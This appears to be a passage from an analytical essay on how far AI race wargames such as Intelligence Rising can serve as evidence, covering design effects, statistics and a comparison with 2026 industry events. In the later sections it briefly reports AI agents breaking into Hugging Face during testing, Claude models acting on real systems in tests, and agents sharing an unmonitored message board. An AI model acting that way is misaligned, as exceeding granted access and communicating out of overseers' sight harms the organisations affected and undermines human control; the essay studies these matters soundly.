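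A game at George Mason University in November 2025 went differently. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, played Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform under naval escort had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coast guard ships, complained to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage that presented Norway as the aggressor. The attachés recognised this style of pressure and disagreed about how to respond.

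The model never made a nuclear threat. Four outside experts on Russia reviewed its moves and generally found it too rational. One said that the model was logical and measured, and that the Kremlin is not always so.

Much of this comes from the prompt. The designers told the model to weigh the interests of Russian institutions and to subtract a penalty for escalation, which was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Wolfe acknowledges that the penalty rewarded caution. The designers also gave the Putin government the greatest weight but did not describe Putin's own habits or appetite for risk, so the model played the government as an institution rather than Putin himself. The prompt included rules for changing course, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but the adjustments were too small to make much difference.

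Wolfe also thinks the model's training on a broad range of text inclined it towards measured, consensus-style answers. That is plausible, but the game used only one model and one prompt, so it can't show how much of the model's caution came from its training and how much from the prompt. Running the same crisis without the penalty would have been an easy way to find out.

The contrast with Payne's games is a reason to be wary of citing a language model's behaviour as a forecast. In one design the models used nuclear weapons almost every time, while in the other the model did not even threaten to. The models, scenarios and instructions all differed, so either result could be mostly a product of its design, and neither is much of a guide to how a real government would act.

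The model playing Russia also made mistakes that a well-informed human might have avoided. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas that Russia does not sell to Poland, and it justified a safety zone with a maritime convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, does not provide for one. The gamemaster was checking the moves for obvious errors but stopped neither. In an AI race game, a similar mistake about chip exports or company law could decide the outcome without anyone noticing.

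The model's explanations were little help either. The prompt asked for a short rationale each turn, but the model tended to describe what a move achieved rather than why it chose that move over others. Wolfe recommends making the model list the alternatives it rejected. That would give the analyst more to examine, although a model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its choice.

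Using a model as a player in an AI race game raises two further difficulties. Models are trained on text that now includes many stories and forecasts about AI races, so a model playing the head of an AI company may repeat the plot of *AI 2027*, as a human player who had read it might. The model may also be playing the company that trained it, or a competitor, and its training could affect how it portrays either.

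Researchers also cannot easily test models the way Green tested students. He could give students a disguised dispute from 1975 and be fairly sure they did not know how it ended. A model may have read about the dispute and recognise it despite the disguise. A fair test would need conflicts that ended after the model's training, and enough of them to show whether it did better than guessing.

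## How to tell players' choices from the design

One question sorts most findings from a wargame. Had the players chosen otherwise, would the result have changed?

In Millennium Challenge 2002, the loss of the fleet was largely due to a player's choice, because Van Riper could have waited. The exercise's design determined the landing, which the controllers would have arranged to go ahead however badly Blue planned its strikes.

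Whether the players or the design produced a result depends on how the result is worded. Any of a dozen different choices could have made "Alphabet secretly broke the treaty in the third turn" false, while "the game ended badly" might have been true almost whatever the players did. The analysis therefore has to start from the exact sentence that someone wants to cite. An analyst can then list a few other things the players could reasonably have done and follow each through the rules and the likely rulings. If the sentence would still be true in most of these cases, the design produced it.

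### Four findings from Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort the recurring events of Intelligence Rising into twelve clusters and usually name the game mechanic behind each one, which makes the game easier to check than most AI race games. The table gives only a rough judgement of what produced four of their findings, because nobody has rerun the game with the relevant parts changed.

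| Finding | Rules | Facilitator | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | Most | Some | Some |
| The United States nationalises AI companies less often than China | Little | Most | Some |
| Parties break treaties | Some | Some | Most |
| The Chinese government and company act as one | Little | Little | Most |

The designers meant companies to pull ahead unless governments acted early, so in principle the government players could have prevented it. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even forward-looking policies often fell short because AI was advancing so quickly. In those runs, companies pulled ahead despite the players' choices. In other runs, governments took strong action on safety early and then moved on to other goals, so the players were partly responsible. The facilitator also influenced the results by ruling on how much each policy achieved. Separating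 these influences more precisely would require knowing how many governments acted in the first two turns and how many of those kept up with the companies, and the designers don't give either number.

The finding about nationalisation owes more to the facilitator. The designers' table of clusters leaves the relevant mechanic blank. The extra checks on American attempts appear only as an example of how facilitators resolve them, so they look more like a habit than a printed rule. If American players had tried as often as Chinese players, they would probably still have succeeded less often. The players' choices also contributed, because American teams usually waited until late in the game and often settled for a partnership with the company. A count of attempts would help separate the two influences. If American teams tried in ten runs and succeeded in three, the checks explain most of the gap,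 but if they tried only three times and succeeded every time, the players' choices explain most of it.

Treaty-breaking depends more directly on the players, although the facilitator decides whether to run the optional defection check. The victory conditions give players a reason to cheat, and the designers call the game implicitly zero-sum. Only a few runs produced a treaty, so "defections are common" may describe a handful of cases.

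The Chinese teams' joint planning is the clearest example of a choice made by players, since nobody told them to do it. The rules may have encouraged it slightly by including one government and one company from each country, but the American teams had the same arrangement and cooperated less closely.

Yet a result that comes entirely from players' choices can still be poor evidence about the real world. We can learn very little about Tencent from this finding, for example, because the mostly Western players may only have acted out what they already believed about Chinese companies.

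### How much a result should change a reader's mind

A game's result is evidence that real developers behave a certain way if the game would be more likely to produce that result when they do than when they don't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and multiplying one's earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a reader thinks real AI companies are equally likely to keep or break a treaty to slow the race. Suppose also that if real companies would break it, players would break it in 80% of games, because they know the industry and portray it well. If real companies would keep it, players would still break it in 40% of games, because some cheat for fun and the rules reward cheating. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2. After one game in which players break the treaty, the reader's odds that real companies would break it rise from 1:1 to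 2:1, or from a probability of 50% to 67%.

If the facilitator had scripted the breach, it would have appeared in the game whatever real companies are like. The ratio would be 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and the reader would have no reason to move from 50%. The finding about the Chinese teams also has a ratio close to 1, but because the players' beliefs would have produced it in either case.

A treaty that holds is also evidence. With the same invented numbers, the chance of no breach is 20% if real companies would cheat and 60% if they wouldn't. The ratio is 1/3, which lowers the reader's estimate that real companies would cheat from 50% to 25%. This is a bigger change than the breach caused, because the design encourages breaches and is therefore a less likely explanation for a treaty that holds. In Intelligence Rising, the most informative runs may therefore be those in which a government stayed ahead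 of the companies or a deploying team kept its promises throughout.

Nobody can look these probabilities up, but Green's role-playing experiments suggest what a good ratio would be. His players reached the real decision 62% of the time. If a dispute has four possible outcomes and the players' mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong ones, each wrong outcome comes up about 12.7% of the time, and the ratio is 0.62 ÷ 0.127, or nearly 5. That is strong evidence from half an hour of play. An AI race game is unlikely to match it, because the real outcome may be one that nobody has thought to list.

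### Why 43 runs are not 43 observations

The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. If 43 independent games each had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, their combined ratio would be about 60 (1.1⁴³), which would move a reader from 50% to 98% confidence. If each had a ratio of 2, the same reader would reach odds of almost nine trillion to one, which is more confidence than anyone should draw from a tabletop exercise.

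The calculation fails because the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising were not independent. They all used the same core rules, and three of the game's designers ran all of them and regularly shared lessons. If a rule pushes companies ahead of governments, it does so in every run, so later runs mostly repeat what the first one showed.

Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that resemble one another. If *n* runs have a correlation of *r* because of what they share, they provide about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent runs. For 43 runs, that is about eight if the correlation is 0.1 and about two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation for Intelligence Rising. The correction matters for learning about AI races in general, but someone who only wants to know how this particular game tends to go can use all 43 runs.

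Rubel describes a large military organisation that built a system for pooling the results of many wargames and deliberately gave a result more weight the more often it came up. But the system mostly processed comments from senior experts, and organisers kept inviting the same ones, so one person with a favourite theory could make it look like a finding from half a dozen games. Counting events instead of opinions can also mislead. In an example Rubel admits is a bit contrived, a type of warship sinks in two games, but in one of them the umpires sank it to see how the staff would report the loss, so the repeated result may not reflect a weakness in the ship.

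In a later essay, *Wargaming for Innovation*, Rubel (2014) condemned the statistical pooling of games that different organisations had run for different purposes. He still thought that several games were better than one, because each explores only a little of what could happen and somebody may notice what everyone else missed. A second AI race game by other designers could help in the same way, provided nobody adds its runs to the first game's total. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask other teams to build and run their own games so that people can compare the lessons.

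### Changing one thing at a time, in every combination

The players' influence is also hard to separate from that of the people running the game. In the list of runs that Gruetzemacher and colleagues published, James Fox helped to run all seven university courses, Ross Gruetzemacher helped to run four of the five conference games, and Shahar Avin ran both games for insurance companies. If university students raced harder than people at conferences, nobody could tell whether the students or Fox's rulings were responsible. Kwa's two AI Futures games had a similar problem, because the brief, the players and the AI's goals all changed between the first and the second.

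A crossed design avoids this by using every combination of the factors that might affect the result. Suppose the organisers of a game about a treaty to slow the race write two scenarios, with the leading company a month ahead of its rival in one and a year ahead in the other. They train two facilitators and recruit two groups of players, one of students and one of AI company staff. That makes eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). They run each combination ten times with new players, assign the players to scenarios and facilitators at random, and count the runs in which somebody breaks the treaty.

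The numbers below are invented. Each row divides the same 80 runs in a different way.

| What the organisers vary | Runs with a breach | Runs with a breach | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | One-month lead: 31 of 40 | One-year lead: 17 of 40 | 35 points |
| Facilitator | Facilitator A: 29 of 40 | Facilitator B: 19 of 40 | 25 points |
| Players | Students: 25 of 40 | Company staff: 23 of 40 | 5 points |

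Here the scenario affects the results most, and the facilitator affects them far more than the choice of players does. An organiser who had used only the close race and facilitator A might have found a breach in 90% of runs, while one who had used only the long lead and facilitator B might have found a breach in 30%. Each could have honestly reported that figure as a finding about what companies do.

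Eighty runs is still a small sample. With 40 on each side, chance alone will often produce a gap of ten points and occasionally one of twenty. The five-point difference between students and staff is therefore no evidence that the two groups differ, and the difference between facilitators is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

The small shift in the last row also doesn't show that the players' choices were unimportant, because students and staff may have made the same choices. To test the effect of a choice, the organisers can branch a run. They save the position just before the company decides whether to cheat, then play on twice, once with the company told to cheat and once with it told to comply. If a war follows both times, the cheating probably didn't cause it. Because the organisers make the company's decision, the branched runs can't count towards how often companies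 cheat.

Researchers have already built games with parts of this design. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a game by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano in which each player received one of four briefing packets. The packets varied whether the crisis began with a cyberattack and whether the player could respond with one. More than 250 people took part. They did not play against a live opponent, which made the results easier to compare but removed the interaction between competitors that is central to a race.

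Long series are also feasible if the games are short. *Validation of Information Fusion* (2016) describes experiments with RAID, military software that estimates where an enemy is and predicts what it will do next. Each experiment had 20 to 30 wargames lasting 90 to 150 minutes, and the researchers randomised which commander played which game and when. The games took about two weeks, and installation, testing and training took about another two.

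An organiser also has to decide which parts of a game to vary, and the important ones aren't always obvious. While working on a nuclear game called SIGNAL, Reddie and colleagues found that players treated a large country at the top of an invented map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, though the map didn't label them that way. If an AI race game calls its leading company "OpenBrain", players could just as easily bring in their opinions about a real company.

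### Changing only the referee

An easier experiment keeps the players' moves and replaces the referee. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) took 378 moves from nine scripted games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He kept every die roll the same and changed only the referee. The referee was a rulebook, an AI that adjusted the rulebook's number, an AI that set the odds itself, or a panel of four AIs.

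In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. That roll was high enough to succeed under the rulebook, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set its own target and required a 12, so the move failed.

When the same AI referee ruled on the same moves a second time, it changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes if it had started from the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% if it had set the odds freely. Replacing it with another company's AI added about three percentage points, but nine games are too few to confirm that increase. Anyone comparing two facilitators should therefore have each of them rule twice on some of the same moves, because an apparent difference of opinion may be ordinary inconsistency.

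The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successful moves rose by only eight, from 271 to 279, because most of the reversals cancelled out. An organiser who checked only how often moves succeeded would have thought that the referee hardly mattered.

The reversals affected some of the exercise's published findings. One finding was that the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the number changed every time Epstein had an AI referee rule again. That finding depended on only 15 rulings. Another, that the players adopted a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings and came out the same under every referee's first attempt, though one repeat lowered it from nine games to eight. Epstein suggests counting the rulings behind a conclusion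 before arguing about how good the referee is. By that standard, the endings of Intelligence Rising are fragile, because the last part of the story can depend on a single safety roll for each team that deploys.

These results come from AI referees ruling on a fixed script, so they don't show how much human facilitators vary or how players would have reacted to a different ruling. The AIs also had less information about the state of the game than a human umpire would. The experiment measured how consistent the rulings were but couldn't measure their accuracy, because nobody knows the correct ruling for any of the 378 moves.

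### How the Intelligence Rising findings were compiled

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising answered three questions rather than counting outcomes. The questions, which they had agreed on with their co-author Alexander Saeri, were what policymakers need to hear about AI over the next ten years; which storylines, strategies and behaviours kept recurring; and how running the game had changed the facilitators' own views.

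Saeri gave each facilitator a reminder compiled from the forms for their own runs. The facilitators wrote their answers separately before grouping them, so the first person to speak couldn't set the agenda. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators' reflections were not fully independent, because they had already been exchanging lessons for years.

For the 26 runs without a form, they had to rely on memory unless there was a client report, and the earliest sessions had taken place almost four years before. People remember a nuclear war more easily than two governments arguing about data rules. The second question also favoured patterns, because someone asked for recurring storylines has no reason to mention the one run that went the other way, although that run might deserve the most attention.

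On the forms, the facilitator was asked to rate how strongly eleven themes, including agreements, military threats and spying, had featured in a run. A table of those ratings for the 17 runs would have been of some use. The paper mostly gives frequencies in words, such as "most games", "quite a few games" and "a large minority", so a reader can't tell how many runs each phrase covers.

Anderson and Dilegge's rules for military games would have barred people with a stake in an idea from running both the game and the analysis. To their credit, Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose nearly everything a critic would want to use against them, including the number of missing forms.

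### The CNA list of failures

In 2004, Weuve and colleagues, from the research organisation CNA and the Naval War College, listed the ways professional wargames go wrong. They began with failures they had seen themselves, then went through each part of a game, from its objectives to its audience. They call a game healthy if it meets its objectives. Intelligence Rising may be healthy by that definition, because its main purpose is to teach. A problem arises when someone treats the results of a teaching game as evidence about companies.

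Several entries on the list matter for that use. One is the preordained outcome, where the design supports only one result and a player who tries to win breaks the game. Another is an undocumented design, which leaves analysts unable to tell how the rules affected the players. Intelligence Rising does well on this second entry, since its designers have published far more about their rules than most. It does worse on a third, undocumented "hand waving", where umpires allow or forbid things without recording why, because the facilitators' forms did not cover the reasoning behind each ruling.

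Another warning on the list is against analysis without data from the players. Downes-Martin, one of its authors, estimated that 90% of what a game produces is in the players' heads and is lost unless someone collects it immediately. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitators filled in the forms, so the recorded reasons for a player's decision are largely the facilitator's interpretation. The team was also surveying and interviewing players, but about how the game had influenced them.

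The list also includes "declaring victory," which means reporting that the game validated the concept. Rubel found it hard to think of any recent military game that its sponsors had not declared a success. He thinks games can expose flaws in a concept but can't validate it.

An outcome's value as evidence also depends on how the umpires reached it. Rubel distinguishes rigidly assessed games, in which the rules determine the outcome, from freely assessed ones, which umpires steer. If the rules of a rigid game represent reality well, an analyst can work back from the outcome to its causes, but the outcome of a free game is weaker evidence. Intelligence Rising mixes the two methods. It resolves research fairly rigidly, with dice, and policy actions mostly freely, so a finding about which team reached a technology first is better supported than one about whether a nationalisation succeeded.

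### What a report should publish

A reader can't apply any of these tests without the right information. For an AI race game whose results someone will cite as evidence about developers, the report should include:

- the rules and the opening scenario, with any rule or check that applies to only one team
- the odds behind each roll or ruling that decided something important, and the facilitator's reason for them
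- the role briefs, word for word
- a log of interventions, including news the facilitator introduced, jumps in time, reversed results and decisions taken out of a player's hands
- every run, including those that stopped early or went against the pattern, with counts in place of words like "usually".

A story in Rubel's essay, printed with Weuve and colleagues, shows why the odds belong on the list. The Naval War College once used a RAND simulation to judge the moves in a large game for students. Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results, and the staff eventually discovered that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25% effectiveness at night. That number dated from before pilots had night-vision goggles and infrared imaging, and nobody had corrected it in years of updates. The players noticed the problem because they knew what their aircraft could do. Nobody has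 that kind of experience with superintelligence, so a bad number in an AI race game could go unnoticed for much longer.

Epstein would add two figures: the number of rulings behind each main conclusion, and the share of rulings that the same referee changes when judging the same moves again. Both are easy to get for a game with AI referees and good logs. A human referee would remember her first answers, so she would have to wait some weeks before ruling again.

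The rest takes more people and time. A facilitator handling four teams can't also write down her reasons, so each run needs a second person to record them. The hypothetical crossed design would take about 3,600 hours of players' time if ten people played for four and a half hours in each of 80 runs. At the Intelligence Rising team's past pace, 80 runs would take about seven years.

Openness can also damage the game. Future players could study a published technology tree and plan around it. Players who expect outsiders to read about their decisions may become more careful. For this reason, Weuve and colleagues note, most professional military games promise not to attribute what anyone said. A report can partly avoid this problem by naming the role instead of the person, but that offers little protection when everyone knows who played the president.

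Reddie and colleagues also describe a trade-off in how many options to give players. A game with few options is easier to analyse but may bore its players, and bored players make careless decisions from which the analyst learns nothing. Adding options makes the game more engaging, but the organisers then need more runs to distinguish a pattern from chance.

Organisers who can't run a full series could send the record of a finished run to a facilitator who wasn't there and ask what odds she would have set for the five or six most important moves. This would take an afternoon and require no players. If her odds are close to the original ones, the story depends less on who was facilitating.

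People who run small games to find ideas can reasonably object that having to log every ruling and repeat every run would put an end to most of their games. Rubel compares games for generating ideas to venture capital, where most investments may produce nothing and nobody can produce a success on demand. If a player finds a way to hide a data centre from treaty inspectors, engineers can check whether it would work without knowing the odds the facilitator set or how the other nine runs ended.

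That is right as long as the report claims only that a player found the loophole. If the organisers also write that companies "usually" exploit loopholes, readers need to see the rules, the briefs and the results of the other runs to judge that claim.

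## How game findings compare with what AI developers have done

The reported runs of Intelligence Rising ended in July 2024. Gruetzemacher and colleagues submitted their findings to a journal that September, and the journal accepted the paper on 8 February 2025. AI developers' actions after that date are a fair test of the findings, because the designers could not have fitted the findings to them.

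The table lists five of the findings, with an event that would count against each and how it had fared by early December 2026.

| Finding | What would count against it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race when research is public | A leading company gives up ground it could have kept | Borne out, although research is no longer public |
| Companies leave safety work late | A company accepts real costs for safety well before it has to | Undecided |
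| Companies say one thing publicly and do another privately | Outsiders with full access find that companies keep their promises | Undecided |
| Governments react after the fact | Binding rules arrive before the harm | Borne out for US federal law |
| States and their companies form blocs | A government treats one of its own leading companies as a threat | Contradicted for one US company |

Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it publishes each revision of its safety policy and was involved in several of the main disputes of 2026. The marks are therefore better evidence about Anthropic than about the industry. The company teams in the game mostly played giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, but the designers concede that smaller startups have led much of the real work.

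### The race between companies

The designers say that a race almost always develops between companies when all research is public. That condition no longer holds, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves write that AI research has become much more secretive. The simpler claim that companies race fits AI developers' record well.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a written commitment to pause training more advanced models if their abilities outpaced its safety measures. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

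The best evidence on the other side came nine months later. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead.

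But Amodei was still describing a race, and the delay did not affect any model already on sale. The delay would be stronger evidence against the finding if Anthropic had kept waiting after a rival overtook it.

### When the safety work gets done

The designers found that companies close to a transformative system either ignore safety until the very end or try to avoid paying for it alone.

The second half closely matches what Anthropic did in February. When it announced its new policy, Anthropic (2026) separated the measures it would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry. It said some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action, citing a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". A company team does something similar when it uses the last turn to ask governments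 to fund safety research. Anthropic may also be right that no company can keep out a hostile state's best hackers by itself.

The evidence on the first half is mixed. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was days from release, senior safety staff warned Amodei that without the right safeguards, the model could help someone make bioweapons. The warning came late, but staff can't fully test a model until it is nearly finished.

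OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of a late response. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models had also acted on real systems during tests, and by early September both companies had paused some training. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who wanted the next pause to come "proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events".

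However, Anthropic has acted early several times. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it says it has taken such precautions even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold that required them. In April 2026 it gave a preview of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to only about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos restricted.

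Anthropic's November delay came before training had begun, and Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects including alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Two weeks is a short time to examine a model, but nobody required the company to wait.

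The designers were also describing the last stage before a transformative system, and 2026 may not have been that stage. Companies that behave well now could still cut corners later.

### Public promises and private conduct

In most runs of Intelligence Rising, players secretly used underhanded tactics while publicly condemning other teams' misconduct. The designers give the example of a team playing Microsoft that signs a treaty against developing more capable AI and then secretly works on such AI.

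Cheating in the games is hard to compare with cheating by real companies because a game's facilitator sees every secret move, while the public learns only about the company moves that are exposed. If companies cheated as often as players and hid it well, the public record would look the same as if they were honest.

Anthropic's dropped pledge does not fit the finding, because the company announced and explained the change. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, but even if it had, it did so openly. The company kept revising the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by 8 July.

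An episode in September comes closer. On 9 September, Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) reported that Anthropic had, for the first time, left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing one of its models before release. Three days later, Amodei called on leading companies to give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops. He immediately committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The two events may be consistent, because a company can turn away one tester and still intend to admit others.

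Critics also question whether the companies are sincere. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI was genuine. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the proposal as part of a safety story that strengthens Anthropic's market position. Both are arguments about motive, not examples of a company secretly breaking a public promise.

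Some private opinions at AI companies that have become known match their leaders' public statements. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Their chief executives were warning publicly at the time that AI might escape human control. Independent evaluators may eventually be able to confirm or refute this finding if they get the access Amodei described.

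### Slow governments

Of the games' findings, the one about governments best matches events. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that the subject had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. Events support the complaint, although Anthropic had just withdrawn a pledge and so had a motive to blame the government.

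On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for oversight and a slower pace. Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. VandeHei and Allen write that there were no new federal laws eleven weeks after the essay. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI development and outlaw the most advanced systems was still pending.

Before any catastrophe had happened, California, New York and the European Union began requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The US government can also act forcefully under existing powers. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-class models worldwide after a US export control order, according to iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally*.

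Governments had paid more attention to AI safety after the release of ChatGPT, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues had seen early interest fade in some runs of their game and thought the same might happen in reality. They suggested that governments might then re-engage only after a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm them. According to Anthropic, policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth by February 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that by September, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, members of Congress were pleading with the House Speaker to keep them in session so that they could act on AI.

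This is the paper's most impressive match because the designers described an order of events that could easily have been different. But the break-in was not the only cause. An election was 51 days away, and an Anthropic researcher had recently resigned, warning that AI threatened humanity. Congress has also so far shown more alarm than action.

### A company against its own government

In the game, US companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. In 2026, by contrast, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and blacklisted it from military contracts. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

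The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in California called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" in August. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September.

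By the table's test, this contradicts the finding. A defender of the game could reply that allies quarrel, and that Anthropic never sided with China. Amodei's plan also assumes a contest between the two countries, since he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. So the games were right about which side an American company would take, but much less helpful about how it would get on with its own government. The Chinese half of the finding remains undecided because there is little public evidence of how Chinese companies deal with their government.

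The designers' separate finding about autonomous weapons is closer to this dispute. US government teams often asked companies to develop them, and the companies sometimes refused. In quite a few runs, though, a company agreed in exchange for resources or favourable policy. The paper does not mention any government punishing a company for refusing.

### What the published games missed

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay endorsing a slower pace, and within nine hours the heads of three rival AI developers, Elon Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, had backed it. OpenAI had also decided not to sell shares to the public that year, and Altman said it had too much safety work to do. On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government the power to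 block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people until developers prove their safeguards work.

No published account of an AI race game seems to describe rival companies jointly asking for limits like these. Company teams in Intelligence Rising lobbied governments about safety, and players sometimes paused before the final systems. But the game's designers called such caution "perhaps less realistic" and found that players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, which became central to the real proposals.

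The companies may agree less than they seem to. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' statements on regulation and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. In September, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He later called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Anthropic partly met Sacks's dare with its six-week delay, but that hardly amounts to an industry slowdown.

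Employees also mattered more than the structure of Intelligence Rising allowed. A company in the game usually consists of two or three players, who are all in charge, so no one plays the other employees. In July, 1,134 staff at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

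Intelligence Rising also checks whether an advanced AI is safe only when a team deploys it, so the game has no roll for the 2026 security incidents, in which real agents broke into other companies' systems during testing. The AI Futures Project's exercise is better suited to such events because one player plays the AI and can misbehave at any time.

### What a match is worth

People could have predicted several of these findings without a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that experts in international relations would expect many of the trends observed in the games. OpenAI's 2018 charter warned that the late stages of developing advanced AI could become a race that left too little time for safety. The designers also point out that regulators were slow to deal with cars and social media, so someone who knew that history could have expected AI regulation to be slow.

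When an easy prediction comes true, it is only weak evidence that the game was informative. Suppose a game that merely reflected its designers' opinions would have a 90% chance of correctly predicting that governments would be slow, and an informative game would have a 95% chance. A reader who thought the two kinds of game equally likely would become only about 51% confident that the game was informative if the prediction came true, and 33% confident if it didn't.

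Where game findings match real events, the match may also reflect what the designers already knew rather than anything about the players. The finding that has held up best is that governments move slowly, and the designers largely built that into the rules. The finding about how companies and governments work together depended more on the players, and its American half has fit real events less well. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the argument that players' choices predict real conduct.

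Words such as "usually" and "late" make a finding hard to refute. Someone who wants the games to look good can count a warning issued days before a release as late safety work, while a critic can point to the training that Anthropic postponed in November 2026, before it had begun. Anyone who chooses the tests now already knows what happened. It would be fairer if people who had not followed the news wrote the tests and others applied them.

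Timing also makes the comparison difficult. Each turn of Intelligence Rising covers two years, so everything developers did in 2025 and 2026 would fit into one turn. Several of the findings describe the end of a race, and those two years may correspond only to its middle.

Developers' staff have played these games too, and that could have changed what they did later. Someone who has watched several imaginary races end in disaster may be more willing to sign a letter or support a delay. If so, a game could have prevented the conduct it seemed to predict, and would then look inaccurate when compared with events. The effect is probably small for Intelligence Rising. Its four runs for AI companies would have reached about 30 to 50 people if they were the usual size, and nobody has shown that any run influenced a company's decision. But AI companies' staff have also played other AI race games,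 and *AI 2027* has had many more readers than any game has had players.

### Written forecasts from the same years

Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to prove wrong. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts and professional forecasters predicted how AI would score on standard tests. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that every such forecast that had come due by 2024 or 2025 was too low. The technology tree, which the game's designers had deliberately sped up, did better.

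Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, a month before the last reported run. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and he expected the US government to start its own project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. Neither date has passed, so it is too early to judge his forecasts. A voluntary accord and a blacklisted company do not look much like a national project, but readers will be able to check whether he was right because he gave dates.

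In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, the leading US company withholds its best model from the public in January 2027, partly because of the danger. Anthropic restricted Mythos nine months earlier. In the scenario, the Defense Department also draws closer to the leading company in late 2026, which fits poorly with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Tabletop exercises helped shape the scenario, so it isn't evidence of what its writers would have achieved without games.

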